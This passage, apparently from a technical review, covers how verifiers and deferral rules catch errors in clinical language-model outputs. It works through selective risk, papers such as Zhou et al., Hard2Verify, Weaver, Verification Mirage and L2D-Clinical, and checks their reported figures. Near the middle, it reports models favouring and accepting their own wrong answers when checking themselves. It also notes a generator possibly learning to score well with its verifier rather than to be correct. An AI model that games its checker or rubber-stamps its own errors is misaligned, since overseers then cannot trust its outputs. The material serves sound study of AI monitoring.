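With an error rate of 10%, a perfect ranking gives 0.005, a random one gives 0.05 and a completely reversed one gives 0.095. The formula shows whether one system beats another because it makes fewer errors or because it ranks them better. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence signals on six datasets. Replacing the old area with the new one substantially changed the order of the signals on five of the datasets.

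The generalised area still counts every wrong answer as equally bad. At 25% coverage, the endoscopy system's accepted errors amount to only 3.7% of all images, but this figure doesn't show that nearly all of those errors are missed abnormalities.

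## Using a smaller model to check a larger model's answer

Token probabilities, repeated answers and probes all come from the model that gave the answer. A separate verifier needs only the text, so a hospital could use one to check a commercial model whose token probabilities are unavailable. A small verifier also costs little to run and can stay on the hospital's computers. But it is useful only if it catches a good share of the larger model's errors, including errors on questions the verifier could not answer itself.

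### Inputs, outputs and training labels

Every verifier takes a question and an answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) write the verifier as a function *V*(*x*, *r*) that equals 1 when it accepts response *r* to problem *x* and 0 when it rejects it. The response includes the generator's written reasoning as well as its final answer. Many systems also give the verifier evidence to compare the answer against, such as a patient's record, an image or the conversation that a note should summarise. Without evidence, the verifier has only its own knowledge and often has to solve the problem again to check the answer.

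The checking model returns either a verdict or a score. A generative verifier is a language model that reasons in writing and then gives a verdict such as "Correct" or "Incorrect". An ordinary language model can do this from a prompt, without further training. A reward model is a language model trained to return a numerical score instead. Scores rank the answers, so the threshold for accepting them can still be chosen, whereas verdicts fix the coverage. Generative verifiers sometimes reach their length limit before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues counted each such case as half an acceptance, which is reasonable in an experiment, but a clinical system would have to defer the case.

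Training a verifier requires answers that somebody has marked right or wrong. A program can do the marking when the correct answer is known, but it will also accept solutions that reach that answer through faulty reasoning. Human marking can catch faulty reasoning but is slow. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of verifiers on competition mathematics, experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. Training a small verifier on the combined verdicts of larger ones takes less work, but the small verifier may also learn their mistakes.

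A verifier's scores depend on the proportion of wrong answers in its training set. Suppose a team trains a verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and it is well calibrated on that mix. In clinical use, nine in ten answers are right, so the odds that an answer is right are nine times as high as in training. An answer that the verifier scores at 50% then has a 90% chance of being right. The ranking of answers doesn't change, but a threshold from Chow's rule would be too strict until the team recalibrated the scores.

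### Whole answers and single claims

A verifier can judge a one-line diagnosis as a whole, but a clinical note may contain 30 claims, most of them true, and a single verdict on the note does not show which one is false. Fatehi and colleagues therefore had their verifier list the claims in each section of a note and check each one against the conversation between doctor and patient. They also ran a separate check for important facts missing from the note, because checking its claims would not reveal omissions.

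Someone must then decide how many failed claims to tolerate. Fatehi and colleagues required at least 90% of a note's claims to pass, after setting aside harmless conventions such as listing symptoms the patient does not have. They also rejected any note with an unsupported claim that the verifier rated critical. A note with 30 claims could therefore pass with three unsupported ones, if none of them was critical. Rejecting a note for any failed claim would be stricter, but it would also reject some flawless notes. If the verifier wrongly fails 1% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, this rule will reject 26% of flawless notes with 30 claims.

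A single wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof, so Pandit and colleagues count a solution as right only if every step is right. To find the first mistake, they either asked the verifier for it directly or asked it to judge every step. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. Judging every step raised balanced accuracy from 70.6% to 76.7% for GPT-5 and from 46.1% to 66.4% for gpt-oss-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. Some weaker verifiers did worse with this method on a related score that penalises uneven performance, so both methods need testing on each verifier.

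### What catching errors is worth

Suppose a generator answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers. The table shows how selective risk depends on the share of wrong answers the verifier rejects.

| Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 900 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
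| 20% | 855 | 80 | 93.5% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 855 | 50 | 90.5% | 5.5% |
| 91% | 855 | 9 | 86.4% | 1.0% |

A verifier that rejects half of the wrong answers lowers selective risk from 10% to 5.5%, while one that rejects a fifth lowers it only to 8.6%. To lower the risk to 1%, a verifier must reject about nine in ten wrong answers.

In general, if the generator's error rate is *e*, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of right answers and rejects a share *d* of wrong ones, then

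selective risk = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*a*].

This is below *e* only when *a* + *d* is greater than 1, that is, when balanced accuracy is above 50%. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones leaves the risk at 10%.

A verifier's ordinary accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, can be misleading when most answers are right. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the verifier that rejects a fifth of wrong answers gives 875 correct verdicts. Accepting every answer would give 900 correct verdicts but leave more errors among the accepted answers. Papers on verifiers should therefore report the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected separately, as Zhou and colleagues do.

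### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The roughly 4,400 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and each verifier then judged samples of eight attempts, half of them correct where possible. To compare generators fairly, the researchers measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

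Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of right answers, whichever model wrote them. The share of wrong answers they caught depended heavily on the generator. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B belongs to a newer generation of models but has fewer than half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B, so parameter count is a poor guide to whether one model can check another.

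The researchers' explanation is that weaker models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models more often make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A separate model that checked the solutions for surface errors found fewer in those by stronger generators.

These detection rates have a large effect on selective risk. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of right answers and the stronger generator were wrong 10% of the time, the generator's selective risk would fall from 10% to 8.8%. If the weaker generator were wrong 30% of the time, the same verifier would reduce its risk to 12.6%. The stronger generator's accepted answers would still be more accurate, but the verifier would remove only about a tenth of that generator's risk, compared with more than half of the weaker one's.

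This effect can bring a weak generator's accuracy close to a strong one's. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but the gap was 2.5 points among answers that GPT-4o accepted. This comparison leaves out how many answers GPT-4o rejected. GPT-4o was also the strongest of the three models, so this was a stronger model checking weaker ones rather than a small model checking a large one.

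Problem difficulty mainly affects false rejections, where the verifier rejects a correct answer. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are judging. On hard problems their own answer is often wrong, so they reject a correct one. Among the hardest problems, 39.1% of false rejections had a mistake in the verifier's own solution. In a clinic, the same pattern could lead to many deferred cases that the larger model had got right.

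A better verifier helps most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% however capable the verifier was. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that the difference between them shrank as generators got stronger, because neither improved the strong generators' results by much. The smaller difference therefore doesn't show that small verifiers work well with strong generators.

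Pandit and colleagues tested verifiers on harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, leading models in 2025, wrote 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, many of them requiring a proof. Experts judged 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong, including any that relied on an earlier mistake. The researchers then ran 29 verifiers on the same solutions.

Weak verifiers marked nearly every step correct. Judging from its scores, Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of right steps and rejected only about 10% of wrong ones. A 72-billion-parameter verifier trained for mathematics scored 37.3 out of 100 for finding the first mistake in these solutions, compared with 78.3 on an older test that used easier problems and solutions from weaker models. A team that tests its verifier on an older model's answers may therefore greatly overestimate how many of a new model's errors the verifier will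 catch.

Some small verifiers did much better. Judging from its scores, gpt-oss-20B accepted about 93% of right steps and rejected about 57% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy on whole solutions was 83.9%, close to the 85.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that had written them. It needed to reason at length to do this. At its lowest reasoning setting it was considerably worse at judging steps, and a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts hardly helped. So a smaller model can catch many of a stronger one's errors, but it saves less computation than its size suggests.

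Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving. Each of the three generators judged its own solutions, and its share of correct verdicts was usually higher than its share of correct steps. They see this as reason for optimism about weaker verifiers. But a verifier that accepted every step would score exactly the share of correct steps, so a higher score means only that the model rejected more wrong steps than right ones. The comparison also provides little evidence about weaker verifiers, because each model was checking itself.

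### Combining several weak verifiers

Several weak verifiers together may do better than one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2026), Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues used a method called Weaver to combine 33 open models. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers and Weaver picked one.

Simply averaging the scores works poorly because some verifiers are much more accurate than others. Weights that reflect accuracy normally require many labelled answers, but Weaver estimates them from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns each score into a vote to accept or reject and drops the least useful verifiers. If verifiers *i* and *j* make mistakes independently, the probability that both accept an answer is

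*P*(both accept) = *πa*ᵢ*a*ⱼ + (1 − *π*)*b*ᵢ*b*ⱼ.

Here *π* is the share of answers that are right, *a* is a verifier's probability of accepting a right answer, and *b* is its probability of accepting a wrong one. Counting votes gives the left side, and a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions gives an estimate of *π*. Every pair of verifiers gives equations of this kind, and Weaver finds the values of *a* and *b* that fit them best. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the votes on each answer into a probability that the answer is right.

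On four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average. Choosing the most common of the 100 answers gave 72.2%, an unweighted average of ten highly rated reward models gave 69.1%, and Weaver gave 87.7%. An oracle that picked a right answer whenever there was one would have scored 91.9%.

Picking the best of 100 answers is a different task from deciding whether to accept one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all 100 answers were wrong for 19% of the questions, and Weaver still picked one. The 87.7% is therefore accuracy at full coverage. Weaver's probabilities could serve as a confidence signal for deferral, but choosing well among answers to one question does not show that a single threshold would work across questions.

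Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model of about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's probabilities. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation. The model that generated the answers had more than 170 times as many parameters, so this is a true case of a small model checking a large one. The small model learned from 80% of the questions in a dataset and was tested on the rest, so it may do worse on other kinds of questions.

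Combining verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two verifiers each accept 95% of right answers and reject half of the wrong ones, and a system accepts an answer only if both do. With the generator from the earlier example, selective risk falls to 3.0% if their mistakes are independent. If the two always agree, the risk stays at 5.5%, the same as with one verifier. Weaver's gains diminished as its designers added verifiers. They attribute this partly to biases that the verifiers shared on hard questions.

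### Errors that the generator and verifier share

A generator and its verifier can also share mistakes, most obviously when they are the same model. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this with six small open models that read both images and text. The models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation and judged whether the answer was right. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong.

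A model might accept its own mistakes because it accepts most answers. To separate this leniency from self-preference, Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. They then used a statistical model to adjust for some verifiers being more lenient and some generators' mistakes being more convincing. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier accepts 60% of another model's wrong answers, these ratios mean that it accepts about 78% to 93% of comparable errors of its own.

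A verifier that solves the question again will often confirm a wrong answer, even when that answer is hidden from it. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time.

Jin and colleagues designed a stricter check, MirageCheck, for answers that the model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again without access to the original answer. It then turns any disagreement into a narrow question about the image. For example, if one answer places an abnormality in the left lung and the other places it in the right, the question is which side it is on. In a new conversation, the model records what the image shows without access to either answer. The system keeps the original answer only if this observation supports it.

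With plain self-checking, the models in this comparison accepted 73% of wrong answers. MirageCheck reduced that to 40%, but the reported averages imply that it also raised the share of right answers rejected from about 16% to 38%. The models' original answers were right only 41% of the time, so roughly half of the answers accepted with MirageCheck would still be wrong. MirageCheck improves on plain self-checking but is not reliable enough to accept answers unsupervised.

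These were small models checking themselves or models of similar size, so the exact rates may not apply to a small model checking a much larger one. The results still suggest choosing a verifier from a different family. Zhou and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found checking across families particularly effective. A provider's large model and its cheaper one may have learned similar mistakes, even though a hospital might find it convenient to check the large model with the cheaper one.

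In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues found that language models tended to favour their own answers and those of other models in the same family. They collected five language models' answers to 3,800 exam-style questions. Ten physicians and nine language models rated the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Four of the five answering models rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did. In five of six comparisons between different models of one family, the rating model was also more favourable than models from other families.

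The best rater, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did (0.694 versus 0.709, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is encouraging, but the physicians could see a reference answer for each question, and no such answer exists when checking a new answer in clinical use.

The models were allowed to abstain but rarely did. Seven of the nine abstained in at most 0.51% of their evaluations (fewer than 100 of 19,000 answers), and two of the strongest never did. Physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult. A verdict from a verifier that rarely abstains is not evidence that it knew enough to judge. A system that needs a "cannot tell" outcome would have to create one, for instance from the verifier's scores or from disagreement between verifiers.

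### Two clinical systems

The next two systems show how a verifier affects real or simulated clinical work, though neither uses a small language model to check a large one. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, fixed rules check a small classifier that sorts notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. The rules draw on a physician-reviewed list of symptoms, so the verifier has evidence other than a second model's output.

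On 5,000 records that the system had not trained on, the rules accepted 72.3% of predictions. Of those, 84.4% were right, so about one accepted answer in six was wrong. If the rules had accepted every prediction, 71.5% would have been right. These percentages imply the following approximate counts.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,051 | 564 | 3,615 |
| Deferred | 524 | 861 | 1,385 |
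| All predictions | 3,575 | 1,425 | 5,000 |

The rules caught about 60% of the errors and accepted about 85% of the correct predictions. A clinician reviewing the deferred records would find a mistake in 62% of them, so the reviews would be worthwhile. Selective risk was still 15.6%, largely because the classifier made so many errors. The researchers had chosen the confidence threshold of 0.60 to balance accuracy against the number of deferrals, not to keep errors below a stated limit.

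The result may not carry over to other records. When every prediction was accepted, the classifier had a macro F1 of 0.65 on these 5,000 records, compared with an average of 0.88 across the three languages in the main test, which kept the hospital's natural mix of diagnoses. The evaluation was also retrospective, and no clinicians acted on the deferred cases.

In the clinical-note system of Fatehi and colleagues, a large model checks a small one, the reverse of the usual arrangement, and 62 of 250 notes went on to GPT-4.1. The conversations were synthetic, and a note counted as a success if it met the verifier's own standard, which only 32.4% of the reference notes met. Besides incompleteness, the verifier found critical unsupported claims in nine reference notes, including a medicine that nobody had mentioned in the conversation.

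Some evidence independent of the verifier suggests that it separated better notes from worse ones. The small model's accepted notes scored higher than its escalated notes on a measure of words shared with the reference notes (0.700 against 0.646). The difference is modest, and similar wording doesn't prove that a note is correct.

The small model revised each rejected note using the verifier's feedback. On the first attempt, 26.8% of its notes passed, and by the third, 75.2% had passed. Repeated attempts can fix errors, but they also give an uncorrected error more chances to pass. For example, if a verifier has a 50% chance of rejecting a wrong answer on each attempt, independent of its earlier verdicts, and the revisions fix nothing, 87.5% of wrong answers will pass within three attempts.

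Jin and colleagues saw something similar when their models revised answers over five rounds of self-checking. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that started wrong ended up accepted but still wrong, and at most 5.9% were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The note system had a stronger, separate verifier with access to the conversation, so its feedback was probably more useful. But in a longer run of up to five attempts, revision raised the completeness score of 176 out of 183 notes while making 165 of them less like the reference notes. The small model may partly have been learning from the feedback what scores well with the verifier, so a team that uses such a loop should also check the final notes against a standard the verifier doesn't use.

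The large verifier also made the system more expensive than using GPT-4.1 to write every note. Spending on writing fell from $2.50 to $0.73 for the 250 conversations, but spending on checks rose from $26.78 to $50.31, because the small model needed more attempts and each one required at least 12 calls to the verifier. Fatehi and colleagues estimate that a cheaper verifier from the same family would cut the total cost by 30% to 61%, but they have not tested whether it would catch the same errors.

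## Learning when to hand a case to another model

When a verifier rejects an answer, a cascade replaces it with a second model's answer. Researchers have tried to learn when to make this switch from cases where they can compare both models' answers with the truth.

### What a handover does to accuracy

If both models are right about a case, or both are wrong, accuracy is the same whichever answer the system uses. A handover matters only when exactly one of them is right, so

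combined accuracy = *A*₁ + *G* − *H*.

*A*₁ is the first model's accuracy. *G* is the share of all cases that the rule defers and only the second model gets right, and *H* is the share that it defers and only the first model gets right.

Li compared Fiorillo, the 4-billion-parameter model he released, with Gemma 4 31B on 1,218 questions about trial reports. His figures imply these counts.

| | Gemma right | Gemma wrong | Total |
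|---|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 1,029 | 100 | 1,129 |
| Small model wrong | 37 | 52 | 89 |
| Total | 1,066 | 152 | 1,218 |

Deferring every question to Gemma gains 37 right answers and loses 100. That leaves 1,066 right answers, or 87.52%, which matches the accuracy Li reports for Gemma alone. An oracle would defer only the 37 questions that Gemma got right and the other model got wrong, for a total of 1,166, or 95.73%, which also matches Li's figure. No deferral rule for this pair could therefore add more than 37 right answers, or 3.0 percentage points.

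The identity also implies that deferring a random share *d* of cases changes accuracy by *d* times the difference between the two models' accuracies. For Li's pair, deferring a random 10% would lower accuracy by about half a percentage point. A deferral rule should at least beat random deferral at the same rate, since otherwise its signal doesn't help choose which cases to defer.

### Predicting an error and predicting an advantage

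Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the first and second models are right about a case. Deferring that case changes expected accuracy by *p*₂ − *p*₁. Many rules estimate only 1 − *p*₁, the probability that the first model is wrong, and defer the cases where it is highest.

These two targets can lead to opposite choices. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clinical notes are very short. Short notes contain little information, so the first model is right on only 60% of them and the second on 55%. On the other 800 notes, the first model is right on 90% and the second on 96%. The budget allows 200 deferrals. A rule that targets the first model's errors defers the short notes and loses 10 right answers, while a rule that targets the second model's advantage defers 200 of the longer notes and gains 12.

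If the second model has the same accuracy on every case, both targets rank the cases in the same order, so a good estimate of the first model's errors is enough. As with a reviewer who makes mistakes, deferring is worthwhile when *p*₂ − *p*₁ exceeds *R*/*E*, where *R* is now the cost of calling the second model.

Estimating the advantage takes more data. It requires running both models on labelled cases, and only the cases where exactly one is right help determine which model to prefer. In Li's test set, exactly one model was right on 137 of 1,218 questions.

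### Training the classifier and the rule together

One approach is to train the first model and the deferral rule as a single network. Training minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, because it cannot directly minimise a number that changes in jumps as the network's weights change.

Mozannar and Sontag proposed an influential surrogate loss for deferral in 2020. The network has one output for each possible label and an extra output for "defer", and together these outputs add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is

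−log *s*(true label) − *m* log *s*(defer),

where *s* is the network's output, and *m* is 1 if the second decision-maker was right about that case and 0 if not. The network therefore learns to raise its "defer" output on cases like those the second decision-maker got right.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, each label's output approaches the label's probability divided by 1 + *p*₂, and the "defer" output approaches *p*₂/(1 + *p*₂). The network chooses its largest output, so it defers exactly when *p*₂ is greater than the probability of the most likely label. Suppose two diagnoses have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the second decision-maker is right on 80% of such cases (*p*₂ = 0.8), the outputs are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, and the network defers. At 60% (*p*₂ = 0.6), they are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and it gives the first diagnosis.

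A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it also leads to the best possible deferral decisions. Montreuil and colleagues prove a bound for choosing among models with fixed weights. If costs lie between 0 and 1, and the average surrogate loss is within *u* of its minimum, the average cost of the decisions is within 2√*u* of the best possible. The bound guarantees a cost within 0.01 of the best only if *u* is at most 0.000025. Training may do much better than this worst case, but Montreuil and colleagues also cite work in which networks trained with such losses underfit, failing to learn patterns in the data.

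Training with this loss requires the second decision-maker's answer to every training case, which is expensive when the decision-maker is a doctor. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, had no such answers and gave deferral the same weight for every patient. Their rule can therefore learn which patients the first model is likely to get wrong, but not which patients doctors diagnose well.

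In Liu and colleagues' method, 50 networks with different random starting weights each estimate the probability of a disease. A smaller network then takes these probabilities and two measures of their uncertainty, and returns either a diagnosis or "defer". Liu and colleagues compared this method with a single network trained to defer without the uncertainty measures. The table gives the share of patients each method deferred when both reached the same F1 score, which combines sensitivity (the share of true cases found) with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. It also gives sensitivity among the patients each method did not defer.

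| Condition | F1 | Deferred, one network | Deferred, 50 networks | Sensitivity, one network | Sensitivity, 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.88 | 55% | 38% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Any comorbidity | 0.82 | 54% | 49% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.96 | 69% | 36% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.84 | 75% | 51% | 0.42 | 0.85 |

For pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, the new method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the single network. This is a large reduction in work for doctors, but the uncertainty measures may not explain it, because the new method also used 50 networks instead of one. On the chest X-rays, all 50 networks gave every patient the same diagnosis, so the measure based on their votes was zero for everyone. Liu and colleagues did not test a plain threshold on the networks' average probability, which would have shown whether the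 second stage was necessary.

The F1 score of 0.84 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) cannot be the score for finding the disease, because F1 cannot exceed 0.59 when sensitivity is 0.42. It is consistent with a score calculated for the patients without the disease. At "equal F1", the single network missed 58% of the collapsed lungs among the patients it kept, while the new method missed 15%. The comparison for pleural effusion is fairer because the sensitivities are close.

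The method's loss function is also worth checking before reproducing the method. As printed, it puts an adjustable weight on the deferral term, so a larger weight should increase deferral, but in the experiments a larger weight reduced it.

### Cascades of models that are already trained

Retraining the first model is often impossible or too expensive, so most cascades add a rule to models that are already trained. Viola and Jones used a cascade in 2001 to detect objects in images faster. Chen, Zaharia and Zou applied the idea to large language models in 2023 with FrugalGPT, which queries models in order of increasing cost and stops when a trained scorer scores an answer highly enough. On general benchmarks it cut costs by up to 98% at similar accuracy, according to the summary in *L2D-Clinical*.

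A cascade can also cost more than the large model alone, because deferred cases run through both models. If the small model costs 20% as much per case as the large one, deferring every case costs 120% of the large model's price. The cascade saves money only if it defers fewer than 80% of cases.

A scorer like FrugalGPT's rates the first model's answer regardless of what the next model would do. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gatekeeper, a training method that also ignores the next model. Gatekeeper trains the small model further before it joins the cascade. The loss raises the model's confidence on training examples it gets right and pushes its probabilities towards an equal share for every option on those it gets wrong. A weight balances these two terms, and an ordinary confidence threshold then determines which cases to defer. Rabanser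 and colleagues report substantially better deferral on image and language tasks.

They assume that the small model also makes every mistake the large one makes. If so, *H* is zero and a handover can never reduce accuracy. The assumption may be roughly true when the two models have had similar training. But Li trained only the small model for the task, not Gemma, and the small model was right on 100 questions that Gemma got wrong.

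A rule can also hand a case over while the first model is still writing. After each token, the rule in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) updates the probability that the first model's answer will be correct, and it hands the case over if that probability falls below a threshold. At the last token, the threshold is *p*₂ − *R*/*E*, as above. Before that, it also depends on the cost of the remaining tokens and the value of waiting for more evidence.

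In Shaikh's simulation, the small model alone was right 60% of the time and the large one 90%. The best policy deferred 40% of cases and reached 96% accuracy. Shaikh cautions against drawing conclusions from its lead over the large model, because the simulation made the large model equally accurate on easy and hard cases. The policy also needed a reliable signal of when the small model was wrong. When 30% of the small model's wrong answers produced the same signals as right ones, the rule deferred fewer cases and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. In a first test on real code-writing models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, stopping the small model partway through its answer gave better results than letting it finish, for the same amount of compute.

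### L2D-Clinical, step by step

*L2D-Clinical* fits its deferral rule after training the first model. In its main experiment, BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text, decides whether a sentence describes a harmful effect of a drug. The rule can pass the sentence to GPT-5-nano instead.

BioBERT reads the sentence and gives a probability for "yes" and "no". The system then computes 18 features, five describing BioBERT's uncertainty and 13 describing the text. The paper names three of the uncertainty features: the top probability, the margin and the entropy. The text features include length and whether the text contains phrases such as "caused by" or words such as "fatal". A logistic regression combines the features into a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, GPT-5-nano answers instead.

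The researchers fit the regression to predict whether BioBERT is wrong, without using GPT-5-nano's answers. They use those answers only to choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 for the two models together. The rule can therefore learn how often to defer to GPT-5-nano, but not which sentences GPT-5-nano handles well. The researchers nevertheless attribute their results to the rule deferring when BioBERT is likely to fail and GPT-5-nano is likely to be right.

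The score overstates the probability of error, although the paper describes such scores as well calibrated. This is because the fitting gives BioBERT's few wrong answers as much total weight as its right ones. Training a verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong answers distorts its scores in the same way. If BioBERT is wrong on about 5% of sentences, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of error of about 5%.

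The paper presents the regression's weights, including −0.71 for the margin and −0.54 for the top probability, as an explanation that clinicians can check. With only two answers, the margin equals twice the top probability, minus one, so the two features become identical once they are on a common scale. This form of regression gives identical features identical weights, so the reported weights cannot come from the procedure that the paper describes.

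### How large the gains are

On 500 test sentences, BioBERT alone was right 94.8% of the time and GPT-5-nano 83.4%. The learned rule deferred 7% of sentences to GPT-5-nano and raised accuracy to 95.8%, or 479 correct answers compared with BioBERT's 474. A fixed threshold on BioBERT's top probability gave 477 correct answers, two fewer than the learned rule.

The oracle's accuracy of 96.8% means GPT-5-nano alone was right on 10 sentences. The rule must therefore have corrected five to 10 errors and introduced at most five. Even if it corrected five and introduced none, a rule as likely to harm as to help would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 16. The paper gives no confidence intervals. According to the paper, differences in F1 below 0.01 may be due to chance, and the learned rule beat the fixed threshold by 0.007.

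The researchers may also have chosen the rule's threshold on the same sentences they tested it on. Choosing the threshold required GPT-5-nano's answers, and to save money they ran that model on only these 500 sentences. They appear to have used cross-validation to fit the regression, which guards against some overestimation of the rule's performance, but not necessarily the part caused by the choice of threshold.

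The paper's analysis of the remaining errors does not match its results. It describes 36 errors, but an accuracy of 95.8% leaves 21. The analysis may have used F1 instead of accuracy, since the system's F1 is 0.928 and 500 × (1 − 0.928) is 36. The breakdown of these errors includes 19 sentences that both models got wrong, but the oracle's accuracy implies only 16. It also includes 11 sentences that deferral changed from right to wrong. For a net gain of five correct sentences, deferral would have had to correct 16 others, but it could have corrected at most 10.

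A second experiment gave a larger gain. ClinicalBERT, a similar small model, classified treatment outcomes in hospital discharge notes as effective, adverse or neutral. It was right on 264 of 279 test cases, and GPT-5-nano was right on 270. Deferring 16.8% of cases from ClinicalBERT to GPT-5-nano raised the total to 275. Here the error analysis matches the totals, since deferral corrected 12 cases and replaced one correct answer with a wrong one. F1 rose by 9.3 percentage points and accuracy by only 4, because this version of F1 gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones.

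Deferral clearly beats ClinicalBERT alone on these cases, but its lead over using GPT-5-nano for everything is less certain. The two systems differed on seven cases, and the cascade was right on six of them. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Even if the cascade is no more accurate, it would be much cheaper. The paper states that the rule was right in 68% of its predictions that ClinicalBERT would fail, but this cannot explain the cascade's success. The rule deferred about 47 cases and ClinicalBERT made only 15 errors, so at most about a third of those predictions could have been right.

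The test cases were also easier than a hospital's would be. The researchers extracted 3,321 cases from 2,000 discharge notes and had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 label each one. They kept the 2,782 on which the two models agreed and dropped the other 16%, which probably included many of the ambiguous cases where a deferral rule is most useful. This filter may also favour GPT-5-nano, which belongs to the same family as GPT-5.2. A human expert agreed with all 139 labels in a random sample, but that sample came from the cases the researchers had kept.

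The table compares the two experiments with Li's, using counts implied by the reported results.

| Task | Cases | Only first model right | Only second model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse drug effects | 500 | 67 | 10 | 16 |
| Treatment outcomes | 279 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Trial reports | 1,218 | 100 | 37 | 52 |

Even deferring every case would have improved accuracy on treatment outcomes, but a careless deferral rule could easily lower it on adverse effects and trial reports.

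*L2D-Clinical* claims that its main novelty is allowing the second model to be worse overall, and says that earlier work assumed an expert who was always better. But Madras and colleagues had already allowed for a doctor who does worse than the model on some patients. *L2D-Clinical*'s contribution is an example from clinical text where a second model that is worse overall still corrects a few of the first one's mistakes.

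### A pre-registered test

Li's deferral experiment is a stricter test of whether learning a rule helps. He registered his analysis plan before the small model had answered any test questions, and he fitted and froze the learned rule on separate validation questions. However, he had already used the test set to evaluate the sister model and Gemma, so it was not wholly new. He compared the learned rule with simpler rules at four deferral rates. The table gives the combined accuracy at each rate, and the oracle reaches 95.73% at all four.

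| Deferred | Lowest top probability | Learned rule | Random | Gemma's highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.35% | 93.35% | 92.18% | 92.69% |
| 20% | 91.71% | 91.63% | 91.66% | 92.61% |
| 30% | 89.66% | 89.66% | 91.14% | 92.45% |
| 50% | 87.68% | 87.77% | 90.11% | 92.61% |

The learned rule had no detectable advantage over a threshold on the small model's top probability. The confidence intervals for the difference ranged from a loss of 0.48 percentage points to a gain of 0.41, at most about six questions in either direction. Li points out that the rule had few useful cases to learn from. If the validation set resembled the test set, Gemma alone would have been right on about 38 of the 1,237 validation questions.

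At a deferral rate of 10%, both rules got eight more answers right than the small model alone, which scored 92.69%. Li did not calculate an uncertainty interval for this gain and does not claim an improvement. The sister model lost 14 right answers at the same rate, so the gain of eight may not be real.

At deferral rates of 30% and above, deferring the small model's least confident answers was worse than deferring at random. The low-confidence questions were difficult, but most of them were even harder for Gemma. At a 20% rate, the small model was right on 179 of the 243 deferred questions and Gemma on about 167. At 50%, the cascade lost 61 right answers, nearly all of the 63 it would lose by deferring every question.

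Deferring the questions on which Gemma was most confident barely changed accuracy at any deferral rate, probably because both models were right on most of those questions. This rule also saves no money, since Gemma has to answer every question before the rule can be applied.

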